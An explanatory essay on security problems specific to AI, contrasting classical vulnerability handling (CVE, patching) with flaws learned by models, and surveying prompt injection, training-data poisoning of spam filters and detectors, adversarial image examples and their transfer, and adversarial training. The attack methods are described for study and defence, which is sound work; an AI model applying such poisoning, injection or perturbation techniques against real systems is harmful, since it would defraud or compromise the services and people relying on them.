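# Security problems specific to AI: flaws in learned models, unreliable output and their spread to users

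## What classical information security assumes, and how a large model is built and used

AI security deals with weaknesses in systems that contain a machine-learning model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. Much of the work is the same as for any other software, because a model sits in a file, runs on a server and answers over a network. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the model as one component of a larger system that also includes data storage and ordinary software. But security faults in traditional software typically lie in the code, while those in a learned model often come from the data, the learning process or the mathematics of the model, according to *Understanding AI security*, a guide from AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied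 AI.

People disagree about whether that difference calls for a separate kind of security. Both sides assume their readers know how security teams handle software faults and how a large model is built.

### Properties, faults and repairs

NIST, the US standards institute, defines information security as protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the U.S. Code (2011), confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper changes or destruction, and it includes authenticity. Availability means timely and reliable access. None of these properties requires the information to be true. If a shop's clerk types a wrong price into the catalogue and nobody tampers with it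 afterwards, the price still has integrity in this sense.

Suppose an online furniture shop's website shows customers their past invoices. The page looks up an invoice by its number, but the programmer forgot to check that the invoice belongs to the person asking. The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can use to break a security property (here confidentiality). An exploit is a working method of using that weakness, in this case requesting an invoice by another customer's invoice number. A patch is a change to the program that fixes the vulnerability, here by adding the check. A careful shop would have written a threat model beforehand, stating what needs protecting, who might attack it, what access they have and what they want. A threat model limited to outsiders would not cover this attack, because the attacker is a customer with a valid account.

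Suppose the shop bought its website software from a supplier, and a thousand other shops run the same product. A researcher who finds the flaw usually reports it to the supplier in private. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the common elements of a disclosure policy but do not prescribe a particular one. These elements include an embargo, during which the flaw stays secret while the supplier develops a fix, and an agreed date for making the flaw public.

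The flaw then gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw one identifier so that everybody can refer to it unambiguously. Several kinds of organisation can assign numbers, and the supplier often has the first opportunity. If the supplier cannot assign numbers and will not request one, or nobody can reach it, the finder can apply to MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme and is the last resort for assigning numbers. The published record must name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw (unless the authority cannot yet determine it) and include a public reference. It should also list the fixed versions.

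NIST copies these records into its National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts used to add severity scores and lists of affected configurations, but they have fallen behind. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 2026 NIST has prioritized flaws that attackers already exploit, flaws in software the US government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and browsers.

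Suppliers deliver repairs to users in regular updates, which have become very large. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The repairs protect users only once whoever runs the software installs the update.

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities (CVEs) roughly doubled within a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026 up to mid-November, 100,222 from the security vendor VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools. These tools find flaws in software generally, which is a separate matter from flaws inside AI models. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité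 recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of known flaws. The median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

### Four assumptions behind the routine

The routine of finding, numbering and patching flaws, then distributing the patches, works only if the following assumptions hold at least roughly. No rulebook lists them.

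One assumption is that somebody has specified how the system should behave. The invoice page is faulty because everyone involved agrees that customers should see only their own invoices. The CVE Program includes this assumption in its definition of a vulnerability, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters because few suppliers write down everything their product must never do, and because expectations change. The program's rules give the example of plain-text network protocols, which became vulnerabilities partly because attitudes to them changed. A loose specification can therefore be enough, provided that people can look at a given behaviour and agree that it breaks the policy.

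A fault also has a location. A CVE record should identify the affected components, functions or commands in enough detail to distinguish the flaw from others. Smith and Ingram mention CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to outside data and programs. The flaw was in a component called LLMMathChain, which used a Python function that runs text as program code, so an attacker could run code of their choice. Location also affects how the CVE Program counts flaws. Two flaws get separate numbers if a supplier could fix each without the other, and products that share the same vulnerable code share one number. There is always something identifiable to change, though it need not be a line of code. If a technical specification offers no secure way of using it, a single number covers every product that follows it.

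Somebody must also be able to check the repair. This is easy for the invoice page. An engineer sends the old malicious request to the new version, confirms that it is refused, and adds that request to the tests that run before each release. The engineer can also read the changed lines and see why the check will stop the same request for any other invoice number. Some repairs are incomplete, and the CVE rules allow a new number for any insecurity that remains. Smith and Ingram describe how a model file for Keras, a library for building neural networks, could carry hidden code that ran when somebody opened the file. The Keras developers added a safe mode to block this, but the repair left a gap that could be located exactly. For compatibility, the library still handled files from version 2.12 or earlier in the old, vulnerable way.

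The remaining assumption is that a system can keep instructions apart from data. If the shop's search box pastes whatever a customer types into a database command, a customer who types a fragment of database language can change the command itself. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the command first, with an empty slot, and sends the customer's text separately to fill it. The command is already set by then, so the database treats the text as something to search for, whatever it contains. Programmers still forget to use parameterised queries, so such flaws keep turning up.

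### How a large model comes about and runs

A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. For a language model, the data is mostly text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. "Table" may be one token, while an unusual surname may be four or five. The model takes a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

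Training begins with pre-training. The weights start out random, and the training program runs the model over a vast collection of text, at each position comparing the model's prediction with the token that really came next. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens, the program adjusts $\theta$ in small steps so as to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

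which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Nothing in this formula mentions facts, manners or security. Whatever the model picks up about them, it picks up because it helps to predict text.

Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, more selective material, such as example conversations written by people or ratings of the model's own answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses certain requests. It changes the same weights in the same kind of small steps and does not create a separate list of rules.

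Engineers therefore write the programs that train and run the model, which are ordinary code, but they do not write the model's behaviour. Course notes from Rutgers University state that neural networks "are not designed directly" and that even their engineers cannot predict the output for a specific input. This is true in the sense that engineers cannot work out the output by reading the weights, though they can run the model to see it. Problems that enter during training last until somebody changes the weights again, although AI Sweden calls them permanent.

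While the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and everything specific to a request arrives in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. In a commercial product, the prompt usually begins with the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt. The conversation so far follows, often with passages from company documents that a search program has selected as relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Markers separate these parts, but the model receives everything, including the markers, as one sequence of tokens. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text from an untrusted source works as an instruction.

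A system prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. According to the Rutgers notes, in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The notes attribute this to a system-prompt instruction worded so generally that it applied to every query.

The output comes one token at a time. The software turns the score $z_i$ of each candidate token into a probability,

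$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. $T$, the temperature, is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. With three candidates scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the top candidate a probability of about 67%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives it about 87%. Two identical questions can thus get different answers from identical weights.

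So far the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools. The prompt then includes a description of the available tools, such as one that looks up an order, and fine-tuning has made the model likely to write a request in a fixed format where a tool would help. A surrounding program checks the output for that format, carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The program, not the model, accesses the order database, with whatever permissions somebody has granted it. Smith and Ingram point out that when a model is connected to a database or a terminal, its output can end up as executed commands.

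### One product and the parties behind it

Suppose the furniture shop now wants an assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries and returns. The chain behind it begins years earlier with data suppliers: websites, publishers, forum users, and firms that sell labelled examples. Smith and Ingram note that collecting and labelling enough good data is too expensive for most organisations, which therefore rely on public or commercial datasets. A model developer trains the model on such data. A model host runs it on its servers and lets customers send prompts over the internet. The host may be the developer or a cloud company. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts someone else's model into its own product. The shop's customer is the end user.

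A customer writes that her table is late. The shop's program searches the delivery policy, combines the relevant passage with the system prompt and her message, and sends the resulting prompt to the host. The model outputs a request to use the order-lookup tool. The shop's program confirms that the order is hers, looks it up and sends the result to the host. The model then outputs an answer in plain language, which the shop's program displays. The exchange takes a few seconds. Five parties contributed to the answer, and what each can see of it differs greatly.

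| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its own texts; seldom whether a developer used them | Its own texts, until a developer collects them |
| Model developer | The training data (far too much to read in full), the weights, its own test results | The choice of data, the weights, the release of new versions |
| Model host | The weights file, and the prompts and outputs on its servers | The server software, added filters, the version on offer |
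| Deployer | Its system prompt, documents, tools and chat logs; not the weights or the training data | The same items, tool permissions, the choice of model; sometimes fine-tuning through the host |
| End user | Her own messages and the answers; seldom the system prompt or the name of the model | Her own messages and any files she uploads |

The entries depend on the arrangement. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a shop that runs such a model on its own machines is both deployer and host. It can then retrain the model, though it will rarely see the original training data. Hosts and deployers who hold the weights may also compress them, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of the developer's 32, which saves memory but can slightly reduce accuracy. Attackers' access varies too. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has the weights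 and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Anyone writing a threat model for the assistant has to state which kind of attack they mean.

Every party in the chain also keeps and sends records: the shop's order database and chat logs, the policy documents, the prompts on their way to the host, the developer's files of training text, and the weights file. Data security here means protecting these records while they are stored or sent. Its tools are access controls, encryption, backups, and checksums or digital signatures. A shop can use checksums or signatures to confirm that a downloaded weights file is the one the developer released. The term does not cover what a model has learned from its training text or what it puts into an answer.

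## The argument that AI needs its own kind of security

A security team can protect the servers behind the shop's assistant like any other servers. The argument for a separate kind of AI security is about the problems that remain even when the team does this well. Most people who make the argument state only two or three of its premises before drawing the conclusion.

### Five premises and two conclusions

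Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. A flaw can lie in what a model has learned, while every line of its code is correct.
2. A language model cannot strictly separate instructions from data.
3. Nobody can patch such flaws, and check the repair, in the way that engineers patch and check software.
4. A model can do security harm with no attacker.
5. One model's flaws pass to everything built on it.

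Suppose the shop lets customers claim refunds by sending a photo of damaged furniture, and a model decides whether the damage is real. A customer discovers that a pattern of stickers makes the model report a broken leg on a sound table. An engineer reads the program and finds that it works as intended: it loads the photo, combines it with the weights and reports the highest-scoring answer. The weights produce the wrong answer, but so many of them contribute that nobody can identify any one as faulty. This is a learned flaw, and it lacks the location that a CVE record should give.

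Because language models do not strictly separate instructions from data, they have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect databases. Fine-tuning makes a model likely to treat the system prompt and the customer's message differently, but does not guarantee it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre bases its warnings about prompt injection on this point.

To stop the sticker trick from working, the developer has to change the model's weights, for instance by training it further on photos of stickered tables. An engineer can then resend the old photo and confirm that the model rejects the claim, but can't read the changed weights the way they can read the repaired code of the invoice page. A slightly different pattern of stickers may still work, and the retraining may have made the model worse at judging scratched tables.

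The assistant can cause harm without an attacker. It might give one customer's address to another because a search program had put both records in the prompt. Classical security already covers this accident, since the definition in the U.S. Code includes unauthorised disclosure and doesn't mention an attacker. The premise becomes contentious when people also count false answers as security harm. If the assistant invents a delivery date, the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the shop's records may all be intact.

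Ordinary software spreads flaws too. The thousand shops with the same website product would all share any flaw in it, but the supplier could distribute a patch to them the same way it distributed the flaw. Shared models are a new kind of problem only if suppliers can't patch them adequately, so the premise about spreading flaws adds little unless the premise about repair is true.

People draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion from this. The weaker one is that organisations must add new work to classical security, such as testing how a model behaves and planning for flaws that will remain. The stronger one is that classical methods fail for AI. The weaker conclusion needs very little support. If learned flaws exist in systems that people use, somebody has to look for them, and reading the code will not find them.

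The strong form of the argument needs much more support, partly because "fail" is ambiguous. It may mean that classical methods cannot remove a learned flaw, or that they cannot protect a system that contains one. The first claim implies the second only if a team must remove the flaw to protect the system, and those who hold that AI security is ordinary security reject that assumption.

### From spam filters to language models

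Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) raised the question before large models existed. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* discussed spam filters and intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in. Experts used to write the detection rules by hand, but the rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers had begun to let the detectors learn from examples. An attacker who could influence those examples could mis-train the detector.

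The Berkeley group classified attacks on learning systems by three distinctions. The first is whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes the finished system. The second is whether the attacker targets one particular input or any input that works. The third is whether the attacker aims to violate integrity, by making intrusions pass as normal, or availability, by causing so many errors that the administrators switch the detector off.

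They also worked out what one such attack would cost. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius $R$ around the average of its training data and accepts everything inside as normal. It retrains as new data comes in, adding only points that it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a point far outside the sphere. Submitting that point directly would achieve nothing, so the attacker submits points at the very edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. If the detector holds $n$ points, one more at the edge moves the average by $R/(n+1)$. Starting from $N$ clean points, these small moves add up to at most $R\ln(1+M/N)$ after $M$ attack points. Shifting the sphere by $D$ radii therefore takes

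$$M \ge N\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

points. With 1,000 clean points, a shift of one radius takes at least about 1,720 attack points, two radii about 6,390 and three about 19,090.

The retraining program has no faults, so the example supports the premise about learned flaws. It supports the strong conclusion less well, because the defender can calculate the minimum effort the attack requires and increase it by collecting more clean data before the attack starts or by drawing a tighter sphere. However, the example doesn't justify applying the formula to neural networks, because the detector is deliberately crude and the calculation assumes that all new data comes from the attacker.

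Barreno and colleagues did not settle the question in their title. They proposed defences, including a penalty on complicated solutions and some randomness in the detector's boundary, but called this part of their work speculative. Each defence has a drawback. For example, a learner that relies more on prior assumptions gives an attacker less to manipulate but adapts less well to honest data.

They also cited an older theoretical result by Kearns and Li on malicious training errors. For a learner to keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$, the malicious share of its training data must in general be less than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is just under 1% for an error rate of 1%. In practice a small share could do far more damage than that. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues from the same group, described an attack that made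 SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages.

By 2019 learned components were steering cars, and the claim had grown much stronger. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, told policymakers that attacks on AI are "fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks" because nobody can fix or patch the weaknesses behind them. His main example is a stop sign that an image model misreads after someone sticks a few pieces of tape on it. He argues that the attacker has an inherent advantage, because training data contains a finite number of stop signs and an attacker can alter a sign in endless ways. He also argues that nobody can see inside a neural network well enough to tell whether it is under attack or just doing a bad job.

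The point about endless variations is weaker than it seems, because ordinary programs also face endless inputs. Engineers test only a few of them, but they can reason from the code about how the program will handle the rest. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fact that people cannot yet read a network's weights in the same way. That is a limit of present knowledge, and Comiter claims only that the weaknesses will last for the foreseeable future.

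A flaw in ordinary software is unknown until somebody finds it, and is then usually easy to fix, but Comiter argues that everybody already knows about the flaw in AI and nobody knows how to fix it. He concludes that intelligence agencies no longer have to choose between reporting a flaw and keeping it for their own use. This seems to go too far, because a particular attack can stay secret even when the general weakness is public. Comiter accepts elsewhere that a sophisticated attack might leak to an enemy who could not have devised it.

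Comiter was also early to describe how flaws spread through shared models. If many companies rent the same model, he writes, an attack on it compromises every application that uses it. He calls this a monoculture, but grants that a single specialised supplier may be able to spend more on protection.

Comiter states the strong form of the argument most plainly, yet his paper contains a good deal of classical security. Attackers often need a stolen dataset or details of the model, and he concedes that ordinary defences make these harder to get. He proposes a compliance programme modelled on the rules for companies that handle payment cards, which is a conventional measure, although he writes that existing security and policy toolkits cannot solve the problem.

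In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the report "pretty decent" but objected to its term "AI attack" because security specialists already knew these attacks as adversarial learning. A policymaker who searched for "AI attack" would have missed the existing research.

A group of specialists later settled on the weak form. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report on a workshop in July 2022 at which security practitioners, researchers, lawyers and officials compared AI flaws with ordinary ones. They found four differences:

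- AI flaws arise from a complex interaction between training data and training algorithm, which people can hardly predict before they have trained the model.
- Removing a flaw may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and sometimes it is not feasible at all.
- Some flaws are short-lived or local, because a company keeps retraining its model on new data or adapts a central model separately on many devices.
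- People often disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone in sunglasses may be trying to defeat a facial recognition system or may just be out in the sun.

The disagreement about local flaws weakens the premise that everything built on a model inherits its flaws. An attack or defence that works on the central model may fail on the adapted copies.

Musser and colleagues conclude from these differences that existing security processes may need extending or adjusting. In a footnote, they say they do not regard flaws in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) as "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities. But they expect that if a flaw cannot be completely repaired, organisations will more often keep the system running and try to limit the damage.

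Summaries can easily overstate such a careful position. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin began its summary of the workshop by calling the outcomes "somewhat disturbing" and warning companies against reusing their security policies and teams "without substantial rethinking". It mentioned only near the end that the participants saw no need to start from scratch and wanted to try extending the CVE system to AI flaws.

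The workshop's four differences do not include the mixing of instructions and data. The experts met a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the attacks they had in mind were on systems that classify images, sounds or messages. Prompt injection is prominent in NIST's classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) drew up with contributors from the US and UK government AI institutes and from industry. It first divides AI into predictive systems, such as the refund model, and generative systems, such as the assistant. It then classifies attacks on each by the stage in the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge.

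The attack goals largely follow the classical security properties. An attack may violate availability or integrity, or compromise privacy. Generative systems have a further category, misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions. One method can serve several goals. For example, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the model will read later, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Unlike a CVE number, its identifier, NISTAML.015, refers to a whole method of attack, which makes sense when nobody can say which part of a model is at fault.

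Vassilev and colleagues support the weak form. They write that the statistical nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those in traditional software, and that the damage also depends on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. They explicitly exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy, so their work does not support the premise about harm without attackers.

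### Chinese frameworks and the word *anquan*

China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, made the opposite decision. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. It lists six inherent risks under models and algorithms: poor explainability, bias, lack of robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and adversarial attack. Hallucination, where a model presents false content as fact, is therefore on the same list as deliberate attacks. The framework also includes the premise that flaws spread, warning that security flaws in a foundation model (a general model that others adapt) pass to the models derived from it.

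Language helps explain the difference. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which in English usually suggests protection from accidents, and security, which suggests protection from attackers. English speakers who work on AI often insist on the distinction. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that co-hosted the 2022 workshop, defines securing AI as defending it against malicious actors, and AI safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction. A Chinese committee responsible for *anquan* can add false answers to its list without going outside its remit. The framework comes from a cybersecurity committee, but its English text has "safety" in the title and "safety and security risks" as a heading.

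In the second version of the framework, from September 2025, the word covers even more. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, the new version keeps the overall structure and adds a third category for wider effects on society, including pressure on energy supplies and job losses. Few English-speaking security engineers would expect their own standards committee to cover job losses. The new version also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious.

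Chinese authors can still draw the line between accidents and attacks when they need it. 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, a study of how to analyse and govern the risks of language models, divide *anquan* into two halves. One covers harm that arises inside the model without malicious interference, and the English abstract renders it as "internal safety". The other covers harm that outsiders trigger on purpose, rendered as "application security". The same Chinese word appears in both names. The various schemes therefore put the same two problems in quite different places:

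| Classification | False answer with no attacker | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Out of scope | Attack on integrity |
| CSET | AI safety | AI security |
| TC260 | Inherent risk of models and algorithms | Inherent risk of models and algorithms |
| 贾 and colleagues | Internal safety | Application security |

TC260 classes adversarial examples as inherent risks because the weakness lies in the model. 贾 and colleagues place them outside that category because an outsider has to act. Both classifications are reasonable. Hallucination appears on a Chinese *anquan* list mostly because the category is wide, and its inclusion does not show that false answers breach confidentiality, integrity or availability.

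The same study used six language models to fill in standard descriptions of 523 cases from research papers, technical reports and incident databases between 2021 and 2024, with human experts settling disagreements. In 255 cases the harm arose without malicious interference, and in the other 268 an outsider caused it deliberately. This split is weak evidence of how often either happens in daily use, since the study covers only cases that somebody chose to write up. The 255 cases without malicious interference include models leaking private information, which is a breach of confidentiality in the classical sense, as well as biased and false answers, which need not be security breaches in that sense.

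The fullest recent version of the strong form is in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The report gives three reasons why defence by patching is inadequate. First, new kinds of risk keep appearing, because people can attack a model in everyday language and because training on huge amounts of data hides threats. Second, risks are hard to identify, because testers lack standard measures for problems such as hallucination and often cannot reproduce them. Third, nobody knows the limits of what a model can do, so defenders must prepare for unknown risks as well as known vulnerabilities. The institute says the static logic of traditional defence has already failed for this third reason.

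The three reasons differ in strength. New risks also keep appearing in ordinary software, and people still patch it despite the record number of CVEs. The difficulty of testing bears directly on the premise about repair, because an engineer who cannot reproduce a failure cannot confirm that it is fixed. The point about unknown limits depends on the broad meaning of *anquan*. CAICT's examples are poor judgement by models, values that differ from those of their makers, and loss of control, which patches were never meant to fix.

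CAICT is more cautious in the same report's chapter on management, where it says only that companies' existing systems for information, network and data security may not fit AI risks. It recommends strict access control between parts of a network, and vulnerability scans when a model goes into service. One of its examples is Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, which by default accepted requests without checking who sent them. This is missing authentication, a problem with an established remedy in classical security. CAICT's case for AI-specific security is stronger on shared models. It notes that companies building on somebody else's model can only add document collections and filters, which do not effectively prevent the model's own flaws.

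CAICT leads work on an industry standard for AI risk management and drafted safety commitments that 22 companies have signed, so it has some stake in the argument and is likely to see a need for new frameworks.

Zhou Hongyi has a more direct interest. He founded and chairs 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, and sits on the country's top political advisory body. In an interview during its annual session in March 2025, published by Global Times as *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), he said that traditional security solutions cannot address hallucination or content security. He also called for policies to support leading companies that offer "security plus AI", which would benefit a company like his. He may be right about hallucination, but the interview cites no test in which traditional products failed. His remedy is to check answers against professional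 knowledge bases and current online information, which is not obviously a job for a security company.

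## Weaknesses without a faulty line of code: adversarial examples

The refund model that pays out when shown the right stickers only illustrates a learned flaw. Evidence that such flaws exist has to come from real models, preferably on a task where everyone agrees on the right answer. Image classification, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, is such a task, and researchers have attacked image classifiers for more than a decade.

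### A change of one or two brightness steps

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

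where $f$ is the network and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine.

They tried this on networks that read handwritten digits, on a network trained on images from YouTube, and on AlexNet, the photo classifier whose success in a 2012 contest had drawn many researchers to deep learning. It worked on every network and every picture. AlexNet labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set as an ostrich after changes that people could hardly see. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The group called such pictures adversarial examples.

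A network got none of the adversarial digits right, but it still got about half right when random noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial change made the digits hardly readable for people. A team that tests a model on randomly disturbed pictures can therefore miss the flaw.

The flaw also carried over between separately trained networks. The group made altered digits for one small network and showed them to another with half as many units per layer, which misread 20.3% of them. The first network misread 6.6% of the digits made for the second. Stronger random noise fooled neither network. Some altered digits also worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures. These rates are modest, but they matter for security because an attacker who cannot see a company's model can prepare the attack on a model of their own.

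### Ten thousand small pushes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to these examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme complexity.

Take the crudest possible refund model. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and approves the claim if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An honest photo of a sound table scores −0.6, so the model rejects the claim. Now a fraudster shifts every pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each pixel adds only 0.0001 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

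$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0.$$

The score rises to 0.4 and the shop pays. If the fraudster had shifted each pixel up or down at random, the effects on the score would mostly have cancelled out, leaving a typical change of $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.0001 = 0.01$. With $n$ pixels, average weight size $m$ and a shift of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, deliberate shifts change the score by $\varepsilon m n$ and random ones by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The deliberate change is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, here 100, and this factor grows with the number of pixels even if the shift per pixel stays the same.

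No single weight is to blame, since deleting any one of them would weaken the attack by only a ten-thousandth.

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but an attacker who has the network can still calculate whether brightening each pixel slightly would increase or decrease the error, then shift all the pixels at once in the directions that increase it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a network that read handwritten digits. With a shift of 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read, the network got 89.4% of them wrong, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. The attack's success with so little computation is evidence for the linear explanation.

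The linear explanation does not fit real networks exactly. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. If the explanation were literally true, there should be few or no creases between a picture and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported many creases between the two, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. That contradicts the assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues, but a network's output can still rise steadily across many creases, so small changes to the input may still add up roughly as they described.

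### Patterns that are real but fragile

According to the linear explanation, the weakness is a side effect of how networks calculate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the data instead. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps, including faint ones that people never notice.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is a number computed from the picture. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it points to the right class on average. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker applies the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y\,f(x+\delta)]$ is also positive. Suppose a feature favours the right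 class by 0.3 on average, but an attacker can always push it by 0.5 the other way. After the attack, it favours the wrong class by 0.2 on average. Such a feature is useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not penalise its use.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took a training picture, say of a dog, picked another class, say cat, and changed the picture almost invisibly until an ordinary network labelled it a cat. Then they filed it under "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

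In that version they had picked the wrong classes at random. A later critic found that a small amount of ordinary visible information can leak into such a set. Such a leak is a weaker explanation for the result of the other version, in which they always gave each class the same wrong label. Anything a person would recognise in those pictures pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The almost invisible changes must have carried information that holds for real cats.

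This also explains why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures will pick up similar fragile patterns. When the group trained five kinds of network on the second version, the kinds that learned the most from it were also the kinds most often fooled by transferred attacks.

People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial pictures, and did better than chance on most of them. Ilyas and colleagues also grant that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite some that another researcher built without using fragile patterns.

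Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a third candidate explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. The overlap is harmless on normal inputs, but an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once so that the small effects add up. Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap were easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect measurements and could not vary the overlap directly to see how robustness changed.

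Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. The premise about learned flaws holds without one, because the attacks work on correct code whichever explanation is right. But if Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, "flaw" is an odd word, because the network has done exactly what its training rewarded. Its behavior is a flaw only by a standard that people bring from outside, such as the expectation that an invisible change to a photo should not get anyone a refund. Classical security also relies on unwritten standards, and few people would dispute this one.

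### Training against the worst case

The obvious response is to put attacks into the training. In adversarial training the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the error on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The inner part searches for the most damaging change within a size limit $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer anyway. Then the search starts again against the new weights. If each search takes ten steps, training costs roughly ten times as much as usual.

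Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version of adversarial training, which cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected, since random pushes tend to cancel out. Mądry and colleagues later made the full min-max form standard.

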